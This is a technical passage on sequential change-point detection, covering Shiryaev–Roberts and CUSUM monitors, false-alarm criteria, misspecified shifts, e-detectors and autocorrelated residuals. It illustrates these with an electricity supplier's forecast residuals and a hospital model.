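The table compares the two procedures, both without a head start, on independent normal data. For the shift of 1 standard deviation, the worst-case figures come from simulations by Polunchenko and Raghavan. All the other figures are numerical solutions by Moustakides and colleagues.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Average run length | Worst-case average delay, Shiryaev–Roberts | Worst-case average delay, CUSUM | Stationary delay, Shiryaev–Roberts | Stationary delay, CUSUM |
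|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11.14 | 10.37 | 9.64 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 15.72 | 15.08 | 14.17 | 14.31 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 34.13 | 30.58 | 27.35 | 27.96 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 298.5 | 243.0 | 193.5 | 206.4 |

As the theorems require, the plain Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has a shorter delay than CUSUM by the stationary criterion and a longer one in the worst case. For the supplier's factory the choice hardly matters, because all the differences at a shift of 1 are under an hour. It matters more for small shifts. At a shift of 0.1, plain Shiryaev–Roberts is 13 hours faster than CUSUM by the stationary criterion but 55 hours slower in the worst case. With a head start, its worst-case average delay is 202.8 hours, against 243 for CUSUM.

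The CUSUM figures are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. For a shift of 1, Moustakides and colleagues give worst-case CUSUM delays of 10.25 and 14.83, but the simulations gave 10.37 and 15.08, with standard errors below 0.01. These differences are about as large as the stationary advantage of Shiryaev–Roberts at that shift, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, although the theorem guarantees that it exists.

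### Which criterion suits a long-running monitor

*Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) points out that Lorden's and Pollak's criteria both assume the operator uses the monitor only once, until its first alarm, true or false. If an electricity supplier's monitor raises one false alarm a month, an engineer investigates, finds nothing wrong and restarts it, perhaps dozens of times before a real change such as a factory opening. The worst-case criteria are based on a change in the monitor's first hour, but the supplier runs it for years, or tens of thousands of hours. The stationary delay describes the supplier's situation better.

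The assumption that a change comes long after monitoring starts fits other situations badly. Problems are likely when a model is launched, for example because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data or because the live system computes an input differently. For such changes, the delay at launch is what matters, and CUSUM or a head start is the better choice. Changes soon after a restart raise the same problem. If the supplier retrains the model and restarts the monitor every week, and wants to detect shifts of 0.1 standard deviations, the typical delay of 200 hours is longer than the week, so the monitor never gets near its stationary condition. This matters less for large shifts, since Polunchenko and Raghavan found that the average delay settles quickly as the change time moves away from the launch.

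According to *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev–Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013), the stationary criterion is reasonable when a false alarm does little harm compared with a unit of delay. That may be true if an alarm only leads to a half-hour check by an engineer, but it is much less plausible if every alarm takes a diagnostic model out of use. The criterion also treats a change as detected at the first alarm after it, whereas an engineer who has seen only false alarms may dismiss that alarm and restart the procedure from zero. For a shift of 1, this mistake adds about 11 hours to the supplier's detection delay on average.

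### What the average run length can hide

All three criteria limit false alarms through the average run length, which can be long even when many false alarms come early. The statistician Yajun Mei questioned in 2008 whether this average is always an informative measure. Suppose a company installs the same monitor at many sites, and small differences between the sites cause a false alarm every 20 hours on average at half of them and every 2,000 hours at the others. The average run length over all sites is 1,010 hours, but more than a third of the sites have a false alarm on the first day.

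For independent residuals with one known pre-change law, the average run length nearly determines the whole distribution when the threshold is high. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that run lengths are then close to exponential, and an exponential distribution is determined by its mean. If the average is 720 hours, the chance of a false alarm in a given 24-hour period is about 3.3%, whenever the period begins. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that without a head start the standard deviation of the run length cannot exceed its mean. In the example with many sites, if run lengths at each site are exponential, the standard deviation is about 1,700 hours and the mean is 1,010, so no single site with independent residuals could produce that distribution.

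The reply is weaker outside these conditions. With a head start, the inequality for the standard deviation can fail. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) therefore computes the whole distribution of run lengths as well as the average. For dependent or changing data, the run length need not be close to exponential. The bound of m/A on the chance of a false alarm in the first m hours still holds in some of these cases, but it does not cover later periods.

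Alexander Tartakovsky proposed limiting the false alarms in every period directly. Under his criterion, the chance of a false alarm in the next m hours, given none so far, must be at most α at every hour:

P_∞(k < T ≤ k + m | T > k) ≤ α for every k.

This is a stricter requirement than a long average run length. If it holds, the probability of no false alarm in j successive periods of m hours is at least (1 − α)^j. Summing these probabilities over j gives an average run length of at least m(1 − α)/α, which is 456 hours for a daily limit of 5%. A long average run length does not guarantee that the requirement holds. In the example with many sites, the average run length is more than twice 456 hours, but the risk of a false alarm on the first day is about seven times the 5% limit.

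Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, maximize the probability that the alarm comes within the first ξ observations after the change, for applications where a later alarm is as bad as none. They still control false alarms through the average run length. When this probability is averaged over possible change times, much as delay is in the summed-delay criterion, the exactly optimal rule uses a truncated Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which adds up only the likelihood ratios for changes within the last ξ observations. Its threshold depends on the recent likelihood ratios. When ξ is 1, the rule reduces to a Shewhart chart. For the worst case over change times, they have an exact result only for ξ = 1. For longer windows, they prove that a constant threshold is nearly optimal as false alarms become rare, provided the window grows faster than (log γ)/I. For the supplier,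 (log γ)/I is about 13 hours, so the result does not cover a deadline of a few hours.

### The premises

Tajer and Heydari warn that their exact guarantees do not generally hold when an operator uses estimated distributions instead of the true ones. The same caution applies to the older theorems. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the exact stationary optimality of Shiryaev–Roberts depends heavily on full knowledge of the pre-change and post-change densities.

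1. The operator knows the post-change law. The supplier would have to know in advance that the factory will raise the average residual by exactly 1 standard deviation. Pollak and Tartakovsky concede that this is unrealistic and treat the result as a benchmark for the best one can hope for.

2. The change is abrupt and lasting. All residuals before hour ν follow one law and all residuals from ν onward follow the other. A factory that opens one workshop at a time, or closes again after a day, breaks this premise.

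3. Residuals are independent of each other, both before and after the change. This is what allows the likelihood ratio of a whole record to split into one factor per hour. For many dependent processes, theorists have proved only first-order optimality, and only for monitors that use the correct conditional likelihood ratios.

4. The operator knows the pre-change law. The theorems make no allowance for error in the supplier's estimates of the mean and standard deviation in normal operation.

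5. The pre-change law is constant. The stationary result needs this in a second way, because its proof treats each restart as a repetition of the one before. A monitor restarted in January must behave like one restarted in June.

6. The operator sees each outcome at once. The theory assumes that the first n residuals are all available by hour n. If meter readings arrive a day late, the supplier must add 24 hours to every delay in the table, and if some never arrive, the monitor has fewer residuals from which to detect the change.

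## When the form of the change is not known in advance

An electricity supplier cannot know how much power the next factory will draw, or whether the whole factory will open at once. It must still choose a post-change distribution to compute Λ, and the choice will usually be wrong. The bound on false alarms holds anyway, because Λ averages 1 in normal operation whatever density is in its numerator. The average run length before a false alarm is therefore at least the threshold A. A wrong choice only delays detection, but the delay can be long enough to make the monitor useless.

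### The cost of guessing the wrong shift

The design shift is the shift assumed in calculating Λ. With a design shift of 1 standard deviation, each hour's log Λ is x − 0.5, which averages Δ − 0.5 after a true shift of Δ. The average is 0.5 at Δ = 1, 0.1 at Δ = 0.6 and zero at Δ = 0.5. For smaller shifts it is negative, as in normal operation. For a design shift μ, the average is μΔ − μ²/2, which is positive only if the true shift exceeds half the design shift.

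The best possible rate is the information number of the true change, Δ²/2. Dividing the actual rate by it gives the monitor's efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − (1 − μ/Δ)².

When false alarms are very rare, the delay is about 1/efficiency times the shortest possible. Designing for half the true shift gives an efficiency of 0.75, so the delay is a third longer. Designing for twice the true shift gives an efficiency of zero, so guessing low is much safer. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proves a more general result for independent observations and bounded scores. It scales the score so that its exponential averages 1 in normal operation, then defines the efficiency in the same way. This efficiency limits the delay of CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev's Bayesian rule at every threshold, and it equals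 1 only if the scaled score is the true log likelihood ratio.

The efficiency applies in the limit of very rare false alarms. In *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification*, Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2015) numerically computed the stationary delay at ordinary run lengths, with averages of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They used independent normal observations and every combination of design shift and true shift from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table gives some of the delays for an average run length of 10,000.

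| Design shift | True shift 0.1 | True shift 0.2 | True shift 0.5 | True shift 0.6 | True shift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 516 | 215 | 77.1 | 63.5 | 37.4 |
| 0.3 | 805 | 206 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 1,326 | 303 | 44.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 2,635 | 794 | 65.1 | 40.3 | 14.2 |

A design shift of 0.3 is the best compromise over this range. Its delay exceeds that of a correctly designed monitor by at most 56%, compared with up to 410% for a design shift of 1 and 164% for a design shift of 0.1. The excess delay grows as false alarms become rarer. With a design shift of 1 and a true shift of 0.1, it is 45% at an average run length of 100, 110% at 1,000 and 410% at 10,000.

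These figures also show how the delay grows when log Λ no longer rises. At a true shift of 0.5, the logarithm of R wanders without drift until it reaches the threshold by chance, which takes roughly (log A)² hours. For smaller shifts, the delay grows as A^(1 − 2Δ), which is the formula for the false-alarm exponent with the true shift in place of an offset in the baseline. At Δ = 0.1, a tenfold longer average run length should therefore lengthen the delay about 6.3 times. In Du and colleagues' results, the delay grows 6.5 times, from 406 to 2,635 hours, whereas with the right design shift it grows only from 194 to 516. The 2,635-hour delay is still well short of the 10,000 hours between false alarms, and the two times become equal only as the true shift approaches zero.

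### Changes that a monitor misses

If the factory closes instead of opening, the average residual falls by 1 standard deviation, and log Λ falls by an average of 1.5 an hour. R then hovers around 0.6. The exponent is 1 + 2 = 3, so with a threshold of 559 the wait for an alarm is of the order of 559³ hours, or about 20,000 years. The supplier would see fewer alarms than in normal operation and could easily mistake this for a good sign.

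A change can also leave the mean of the residuals unchanged. Zabolotnii shows that symmetry determines which scores are informative. If the residuals are symmetric around zero both before and after the change, any score that is an odd function of the residual, such as the residual itself, keeps the same average. When the spread of such residuals increases, a monitor designed for the mean may still raise an alarm sooner, because a larger spread produces larger chance excursions, but the evidence does not accumulate steadily. A monitor of the squared residuals can detect the increase. But if the post-change distribution is the mirror image of the pre-change distribution around zero, the squares have the same distribution as before, and that monitor cannot detect the change.

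### Averaging over several possible changes

To detect a fall as well as a rise, the supplier can run a second monitor with Λ = exp(−x − 0.5) and compare the mean of the two statistics with A. In normal operation each statistic rises by 1 an hour on average, so their mean does too, and the bound on the average run length is unchanged. The mean is always at least half of either statistic, so the alarm comes no later than it would if the monitor for the actual direction of change ran alone with a threshold of 2A. Doubling the threshold delays that monitor's alarm by about (log 2)/I, or 1.4 hours for a shift of 1.

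The same method works for any number of design shifts. The monitor computes a separate Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each shift, gives it a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and raises the alarm when the weighted sum reaches A. Statisticians call this a mixture. If the true shift is one of the design shifts, the extra delay is at most about log(1/w)/I. With equal weights on shifts of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, that is about 2 hours for a shift of 1 and 220 hours for a shift of 0.1. At an average run length of 10,000, a monitor designed only for a shift of 1 has an extra delay of more than 2,000 hours when the true shift is 0.1.

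The supplier detects a lasting change sooner by averaging the two sums than by averaging the two likelihood ratios each hour and putting the result into a single recursion. The second method keeps the bound on false alarms, because an average of ratios that each average 1 also averages 1. But it assumes that a coin toss decides the direction of the change again every hour. After a lasting rise of 1 standard deviation, the log of the averaged ratio goes up by only 0.16 an hour instead of 0.5, so detection takes about three times as long.

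The supplier can also estimate the shift from the residuals so far and use that estimate to compute the next hour's Λ. Shin and colleagues note that this too keeps the bound, because the estimate depends only on the past, so Λ still averages 1 given that past. The generalised likelihood ratio shows why the estimate must not use the residual being scored.

### Fitting the change to the data

For each possible change time, the generalised likelihood ratio procedure uses the post-change distribution that best fits the later residuals. For a shift in the mean of standard normal residuals, the best-fitting shift is the average of the residuals since the supposed change. If there are m such residuals with sum S, the log likelihood ratio at that shift is S²/(2m). The procedure compares the largest of these values over all change times with a threshold.

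For the five residuals used earlier (0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.8), the likelihood ratio is highest for a change starting at hour 3. The last three residuals average 1.43, and a shift of that size gives a likelihood ratio of 21.8, compared with 16.4 for the design shift of 1. Since S² is the same for a rise and a fall of equal size, the procedure detects both without modification.

The shift is fitted to the same residuals that it scores, which biases the likelihood ratio upwards. For a single residual x, the ratio is exp(x²/2), whose average under a standard normal distribution is infinite. The run-length bound that justifies the threshold A therefore no longer holds, and the operator must find the threshold by simulation or from an approximation for the particular model.

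Computation is also harder. The statistic usually has no recursion, so the work at each step grows at least in proportion to the length of the record (Wang and Xie, 2022, *Sequential change-point detection*). For some one-parameter families, a newer algorithm reduces this to logarithmic growth. The more common solution is to consider only change times within a recent window. The procedure remains first-order optimal if the window is at least (log γ)/D, where D is the information number of the smallest change of interest. For an average run length of 720 hours, the minimum window is 53 hours if the smallest shift is 0.5, and about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight weeks, if it is 0.1. CUSUM with a shift estimated from earlier data needs a shorter memory, which grows only with the square root of log γ, because estimating the shift takes fewer observations than detecting it.

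### Planning for the least favourable change

A third approach is to design the monitor for the hardest change it must detect. The supplier might decide that only shifts of at least 0.5 standard deviations matter, and set the design shift to 0.5. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) notes that this approach often leads to a single recursion, unlike mixtures and generalised likelihood ratios.

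A law in a set of possible post-change laws is called least favourable if log Λ, computed from that law, is at least as likely to exceed any given level under every other law in the set as under that law itself. For normal residuals with means of 0.5 or more, the law with mean 0.5 is least favourable, because log Λ = 0.5x − 0.125 increases with x and a higher mean makes x more likely to exceed any given level.

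*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to changes that develop over time, when the post-change law may vary from hour to hour in an unknown way. The proof has two steps. First, raising any log Λ never delays the alarm, so the least favourable law produces the longest average delay. Second, the monitor is optimal for that law, so no other monitor with equally rare false alarms can have a shorter delay under it, or a shorter worst-case delay over the whole set. The conclusion is exact if the least favourable law is the same every hour. Hou and colleagues prove it for Shiryaev's Bayesian rule and for CUSUM under Lorden's criterion. Both steps also hold for Shiryaev–Roberts under the stationary delay, because R increases with every log Λ and the procedure is exactly optimal for a fixed, known change.

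If a factory opens in stages, where the first workshop adds 0.5 standard deviations to demand and later ones add more, a design shift of 0.5 protects the supplier whatever the timetable. This protection depends on a minimum shift from the first hour, which doesn't exist if demand creeps up by 0.01 standard deviations an hour. In that case, log Λ starts to rise on average only after 50 hours with a design shift of 1, or 25 hours with a design shift of 0.5. Hou and colleagues also allow the minimum to vary with time. But if it depends on the time since the change, each possible change time implies a different minimum for the current hour, and the simple recursion no longer works.

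They tested a CUSUM version on recorded approaches of 35 aircraft to an airport near Pittsburgh. The signal was the inverse of the aircraft's distance. They put a stretch of zeros before it and added artificial normal noise. With the design shift set to the smallest signal in the data, the monitor took 10.8 seconds on average to detect an aircraft and raised one false alarm. This shows that the method can handle a signal that grows irregularly. The test was otherwise easy, because the noise followed the distribution the method assumes and the design shift came from the same 35 flights.

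A change may also end before the monitor detects it. At an average run length of 1,000, a shift of 0.5 takes 27 hours to detect even with the right design shift, so the monitor will often miss a factory that causes such a shift for a single day. None of these remedies helps much, since one day of residuals contains too little evidence.

Lubenia and Banerjee extend the least-favourable approach to an operator who can choose between several data sources, each with its own cost. Their rule ranks the sources by how easily the hardest-to-detect change in each can be told from normal operation, and limits the share of time spent on each source before a change. The rule could suit a hospital that must pay experts to establish the true diagnoses. However, the result is only first-order and concerns a form of CUSUM.

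### Bets instead of likelihood ratios

All of these methods still assume that the pre-change law has a known shape, although the run-length bound does not need this assumption. An analogy from Du and colleagues helps explain why. R is like the balance of a savings account that receives one dollar every hour, with Λ as the hour's interest factor. The interest averages zero in normal operation, but after a change it averages more than zero and the balance compounds.

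The interest can come from any bet that is fair or losing in normal operation. If a residual x averages at most zero given the past, then staking a fraction of the account on a rise multiplies the balance by

1 + λx,

where λ is a non-negative number, chosen before x arrives and small enough that the factor cannot be negative. The factor averages at most 1, so the recursion R_n = (1 + R_{n−1})(1 + λx_n) keeps the run-length bound. Shin and colleagues call a statistic of this kind an e-detector. In general, an e-detector is any non-negative statistic M whose average at every stopping time τ is at most the average of τ itself, under every law that the operator counts as normal.

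If the residuals always lie between −a and b, then λ can be anything up to 1/a. The factor 1 + x/5 used earlier has the largest λ allowed when no residual can fall below −5. To detect falls as well, the supplier can average this detector's statistic with that of a second detector that bets on −x. This requires the residuals to average exactly zero given the past.

Classification errors are an even simpler case. Suppose a hospital's model misdiagnoses at most 10% of patients in normal operation, and let x be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 + λ(x/0.1 − 1) multiplies the balance by 1 + 9λ after an error and by 1 − λ after a correct diagnosis. At λ = 1/9, these are 2 and 8/9, which are the exact likelihood ratios for an error rate that doubles from 10% to 20% (0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9). The bet is therefore as effective against that change as the likelihood ratio. The 10% limit has to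 be correct, though, and estimating it from limited data introduces further error.

Shin and colleagues tried a bounded bet on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They defined normal as an average margin of −1 or lower, assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points either way, and set the threshold at 1,000 games. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned. The example is retrospective and has a well-known answer, but it shows the method can work on data with no obvious model and a spread that varies between seasons.

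Other bets suit other definitions of normal, such as symmetry around zero or heavy tails. An operator with records of past incidents can also use a classifier to place the bets. In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) train one on examples of normal data and of each known fault. The classifier labels each new observation, and the bet is that the most frequent label so far will come up rather than "normal". This detects a fault if the classifier gives each kind of data its correct label more often than any other label.

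### Which rules are e-detectors

Ramdas proved in 2026 that e-detectors cover every alarm rule with a certain guarantee against false alarms. Let T be the time of the alarm, and let σ be any other stopping time. The rule raises its alarm when some e-detector first reaches b if and only if, in normal operation,

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b for every σ.

The earlier bound on false alarms within a fixed number of hours extends to periods whose end depends on the data. For example, an engineer may plan to switch the monitor off at the first severe storm. If the first such storm comes after 100 hours on average and the threshold is 1,000, the chance of a false alarm before then is at most 10%.

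For an e-detector, the inequality follows from the argument that gave the earlier limit of m/A, with σ in place of the fixed hour m. To prove the converse, we take a rule that satisfies the inequality and define M as 0 before the alarm and b from then on, so M reaches b exactly when the alarm comes. M is an e-detector because its average at any stopping time τ is b × P(T ≤ τ), which is at most E[τ] by assumption.

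The theorem does not help in finding a good rule, because the M constructed in the second half of the proof merely restates the alarm. It also does not address delay. Its practical use is to describe what an operator gains by choosing an e-detector over an arbitrary rule with a long average run length. Ramdas shows that rules with only a long average run length correspond to a weaker kind of statistic, for which the inequality between M and elapsed time need hold only when M itself first reaches some level. Averages of such statistics can lose even this property, so an operator who wants to combine several monitors has good reason to require e-detectors.

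### The price of tolerating more normal conditions

A detector that makes few assumptions about normal operation has to keep false alarms rare under many different laws. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that this limits how fast any rule can be. Let Q be the post-change law and 𝒫 the set of laws that the operator counts as normal. If a rule has an average run length of at least γ under every law in 𝒫, then as γ grows its worst-case average delay is at least about

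(log γ) / min KL(Q‖P),

where KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P and the minimum is over all P in 𝒫. (Strictly it is an infimum, since there may be no closest law.) With a single normal law, this is the classical bound with I in the denominator.

The proof takes the normal law P closest to Q and divides time into blocks slightly shorter than the claimed delay. Since the average run length under P is at least γ, in some block the chance of a false alarm, given no earlier alarm, is at most the block's length divided by γ. Suppose the change comes at the start of this block. Replacing P by Q raises the chance of an alarm by at most a factor of the likelihood ratio between them, and because the block is short, that ratio almost certainly stays below γ raised to some power less than 1. The chance of an alarm in the block therefore tends to zero as γ grows, so the delay is at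 least a block long.

For bounded observations whose mean before the change is at most m, Ram and Ramdas show that a mixture of Shiryaev–Roberts statistics attains the bound. With the observations rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mixture uses the bets 1 + λ(x/m − 1) for a dense set of values of λ between 0 and 1, each with a positive weight. The smallest divergence equals the fastest average growth that any of these bets achieves under Q. Some bet in the mixture comes arbitrarily close to this rate, and its weight adds only a constant to log γ. At practical run lengths, that constant can still add many hours to the detection delay. The optimality result also assumes that the observations are independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, although the bound on false alarms does not require this.

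The supplier's bound triples when it assumes less about its normal residuals. If it knows that they are standard normal, a shift of 1 has a divergence of 0.5, and at γ = 720 the bound is 13 hours. If it assumes only that they lie within 5 standard deviations and average at most zero, the smallest divergence is about 0.17 and the bound is 39 hours. Under the distribution of normal residuals that gives this smallest divergence, the residual is −5 in about one hour in seven, and the rest of the time the residuals look much as they would after the factory opens. Hardly any real forecast behaves like this, but the monitor has to allow for it.

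Ruling out such cases restores the speed of detection. Suppose the supplier assumes that exp(x − 0.5) averages at most 1 in normal operation, which limits how often large positive residuals occur. The original monitor is then valid for every law that meets this condition, and the smallest divergence for a Gaussian shift of 1 is again 0.5. Allowing more laws in normal operation lengthens the delay only if one of them is closer to the law after the change. If the mean in normal operation may be anywhere between −0.2 and 0, a rise to 1 is no harder to detect than before. If it may be as high as 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.8²/2 = 0.32 and the bound on the delay rises from 13 hours to 21. If the supplier counts a mean of 1 as normal because some summers look like that, the divergence is zero, and no rule can detect the factory quickly while keeping false alarms rare in those summers.

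## When residuals are autocorrelated

Residuals are autocorrelated when each tends to resemble the ones just before it. For example, a humid week can push most of the residuals to one side for a few days, as an unusual summer does for a season, although nothing lasting has changed. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor designed for independent residuals then counts the same evidence several times and raises false alarms far too often. Modelling the correlation restores the guarantee on false alarms, but a lasting shift then usually takes longer to detect.

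### Why a model's errors persist

A deployed model's errors are correlated in time mainly because the model leaves out causes that change slowly. The electricity supplier's model, for example, does not use humidity, which changes little from one hour to the next.

Overlapping forecasts also produce correlated residuals. Suppose the supplier forecasts demand 24 hours ahead and issues a new forecast every hour. Two successive forecasts share 23 of the 24 hours in which surprises can occur. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) notes that even the best linear forecasts h steps ahead can have errors correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. If every surprise affects all outcomes in the next 24 hours equally, successive errors have a correlation of 23/24, and improving the model would not remove it.

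In other applications, the model scores the same people repeatedly. A hospital's model may score a patient every hour, and if an unusual condition causes one wrong prediction, it will probably cause another.

The simplest model of such persistence is the first-order autoregression

x_n = φ x_{n−1} + ε_n,

where φ lies between −1 and 1 and the ε_n are independent normal noise with mean zero. If the residuals x have variance 1, the noise has variance 1 − φ², and residuals k hours apart have correlation φ^k. At φ = 0.5, half of this hour's error carries over on average to the next hour and a quarter to the hour after that.

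### Ignoring the correlation

Suppose the supplier ignores the correlation and computes log Λ = μx − μ²/2 for a design shift of μ. Its mean in normal operation is still −μ²/2. But the long-run variance of x is

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ),

so the long-run variance of log Λ is μ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The false-alarm exponent, the power of the threshold A at which the average run length grows, is minus twice the mean divided by this variance:

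θ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

The exponent θ does not depend on the design shift, so choosing a different shift does not help. At φ = 0.5, θ is 1/3, and the average run length grows only as the cube root of the threshold. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 hours between false alarms when residuals are independent, but at φ = 0.5 the average is on the order of ten hours.

For a design shift of 1, one can estimate the constant factor that the exponent leaves out by replacing the running total of log Λ with a Brownian motion with the same mean and long-run variance. This gives an average run length of about 43 hours, which is several times ten but still a small fraction of 1,000. Raising the threshold tenfold would only slightly more than double it.

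The same rule applies to other kinds of persistence. For the 24-hour forecasts, if each surprise affects 24 successive residuals equally, the long-run variance is 24 times the ordinary variance and θ is 1/24. If a hospital scores each patient five times and any two of a patient's scores have a correlation of 0.5, the long-run variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the ordinary variance, and θ is again 1/3. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. At φ = −0.5, which could arise if a forecaster overcorrects for its last error, θ is 3 and false alarms become much rarer than intended.

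Published results show that the effect of autocorrelation on false alarms depends on whether a chart accumulates evidence. CUSUM charts do, and Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, credit Goldsmith and Whitfield (1961) with the finding that correlation changes their false alarm rate. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, computed run lengths for a Shewhart chart, which judges each observation separately. He set its limits at three standard deviations of the correlated data and otherwise ignored the correlation. False alarms came later on average than with independent data, both at φ = 0.6 and at φ = −0.6. The limits still exclude 0.27% of observations, but with positive correlation these come in clusters, so the wait for the first is longer. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor accumulates evidence by multiplying likelihood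 ratios, so the ratios from clustered observations compound.

### Monitoring the innovations

The innovation is what remains of a residual after one subtracts the part that earlier residuals predict. For the autoregression, dividing by the standard deviation of the noise gives

e_n = (x_n − φ x_{n−1})/√(1 − φ²).

In normal operation, the innovations are independent and standard normal. If the supplier computes the usual score from them instead of from the residuals, Λ has mean 1 given the past, and the average run length is again at least A.

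The price is a weaker signal. When a factory raises demand by Δ residual standard deviations, x_n has mean Δ, but so does x_{n−1} from the second hour on. Subtracting φ times the previous residual therefore removes a share φ of the shift, and the innovations average only (1 − φ)Δ/√(1 − φ²). Half the square of this mean is the information number:

I = (Δ²/2) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

The first-order delay, (log γ)/I for a required average run length of γ, is therefore three times as long at φ = 0.5 as without correlation, and nineteen times as long at φ = 0.9. The ratios are smaller at ordinary run lengths. The innovations are independent, so the delays that Du and colleagues computed for independent data apply to them. Interpolating between those delays for an average run length of 10,000 and a shift of 1 gives about 36 hours at φ = 0.5 and 170 hours at φ = 0.9, compared with 14 hours without correlation.

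In the earlier five-hour example (residuals of 0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.8), R reached 37 under the assumption of independence. If φ is 0.5 and the preceding residual was zero, the innovation-based R reaches only 16 on the same residuals. It is lower because part of what looked like repeated evidence for a factory was one disturbance that took several hours to fade.

| φ | θ if the monitor ignores correlation | Increase in run length from a tenfold threshold | Average innovation in the first hour of a shift of 1 | Average innovation in later hours |
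|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 1,000 times | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 4.6 times | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.2 times | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.1 times | 2.29 | 0.23 |

The factor (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) is both the false-alarm exponent θ of the monitor that ignores correlation and the share of information left in the innovations. The two roles are related. The supplier could keep the uncorrected score and restore its false-alarm rate by raising the threshold to the power 1/θ. At φ = 0.5, this takes the threshold from 1,000 to about a billion, which triples its logarithm. The score still rises by 0.5 an hour after the factory opens, so the delay also triples. To first order, this is the same delay as with innovations.

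A theory of mismatched monitors explains the agreement. Zabolotnii, whose efficiency formula measures the cost of a wrong score, makes no claim about dependent observations. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, study CUSUM with an arbitrary score on dependent data and show that

(average score after the change) × θ = I − mismatch.

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation between the data after a real change and the data that typically lead up to a false alarm. For autoregressive residuals and a shift equal to the design shift, the data before a false alarm look like a temporary rise in the level by exactly that shift, so the two kinds of data agree and the mismatch is zero. Positive correlation therefore makes a lasting shift harder to distinguish from normal operation, whichever score is used.

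In practice, innovations are still the better choice. The raised threshold also depends on φ, so using it saves the supplier no modelling, and there is no proof that it keeps the average run length at or above a stated number.

### Shifts in the level and shifts in the intercept

A well-known result seems to contradict all this. Moustakides showed in 1998 that if only the intercept of an autoregression changes, correlation makes no difference to detection. The intercept is the constant c in

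x_n = c + φ x_{n−1} + ε_n.

As Polunchenko and Raghavan note, the likelihood ratio then depends only on x_n − φx_{n−1}, whose mean jumps while everything else stays the same. If c jumps by δ standard deviations of the noise, then I = δ²/2 for any φ. The exact optimality theorems for independent data apply unchanged to the innovations.

The two results differ because one fixes the size of the change in the intercept and the other fixes the size of the change in the average error. Each hour's error carries over into the next, so a lasting change δ in the intercept eventually moves the average error by δ/(1 − φ), which is ten times δ at φ = 0.9. Moving the average error by one residual standard deviation takes an intercept change of only 0.58 noise standard deviations at φ = 0.5 and 0.23 at φ = 0.9. These are the later innovations in the table, and half their squares give the reduced information.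 Correlation is therefore irrelevant for a given change in the intercept but not for a given change in the average error, which is usually what an operator wants to detect.

The changes also take effect at different speeds. At φ = 0.5, a change in the intercept moves the level halfway to its new value after one hour and three quarters of the way after two, whereas a factory that draws 20 megawatts from its first hour moves the level at once.

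### The spike after a sudden shift

When the factory suddenly shifts the level of the residuals, the first hour's innovation contains the whole shift because the previous residual does not yet include it. Each later innovation contains only a fraction 1 − φ of the shift. The first hour therefore provides as much information about the shift as 1/(1 − φ)² later hours, which is 4 hours at φ = 0.5 and 100 at φ = 0.9.

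The Shiryaev–Roberts sum can take this into account. For a change that began earlier, the monitor uses the likelihood ratio Λ_n for the small lasting shift. For a change that begins in the current hour, it uses a separate ratio Λ*_n for the full shift. The recursion becomes

R_n = R_{n−1} Λ_n + Λ*_n.

Both ratios average 1 given the past, so the bound on the average run length still holds. On the five residuals above, with φ = 0.5, this version reaches 18 instead of 16.

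Chin and Apley's simulations of other charts indicate that the spike helps when the step is large. All their charts had an average run length of about 500, and the step sizes appear to be in standard deviations of the noise. For a step of 1.5, the best exponentially weighted moving average of the innovations took 5.5 observations to raise an alarm at φ = 0 and 130 at φ = 0.9. A chart called CUSCORE, which looks for the expected pattern of a spike followed by a small remainder, took 138 at φ = 0.9. For a step of 4, CUSCORE took 8 observations and the moving average took 29.

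This is consistent with the size of the spike. A step of 1.5 gives the first innovation an average log likelihood ratio of 1.5²/2, or about 1.1, while an alarm requires a total of roughly log 500, or 6.2. A step of 4 gives 8, which is often enough for an immediate alarm. If the spike doesn't trigger an alarm, detection depends on the weak signal that follows.

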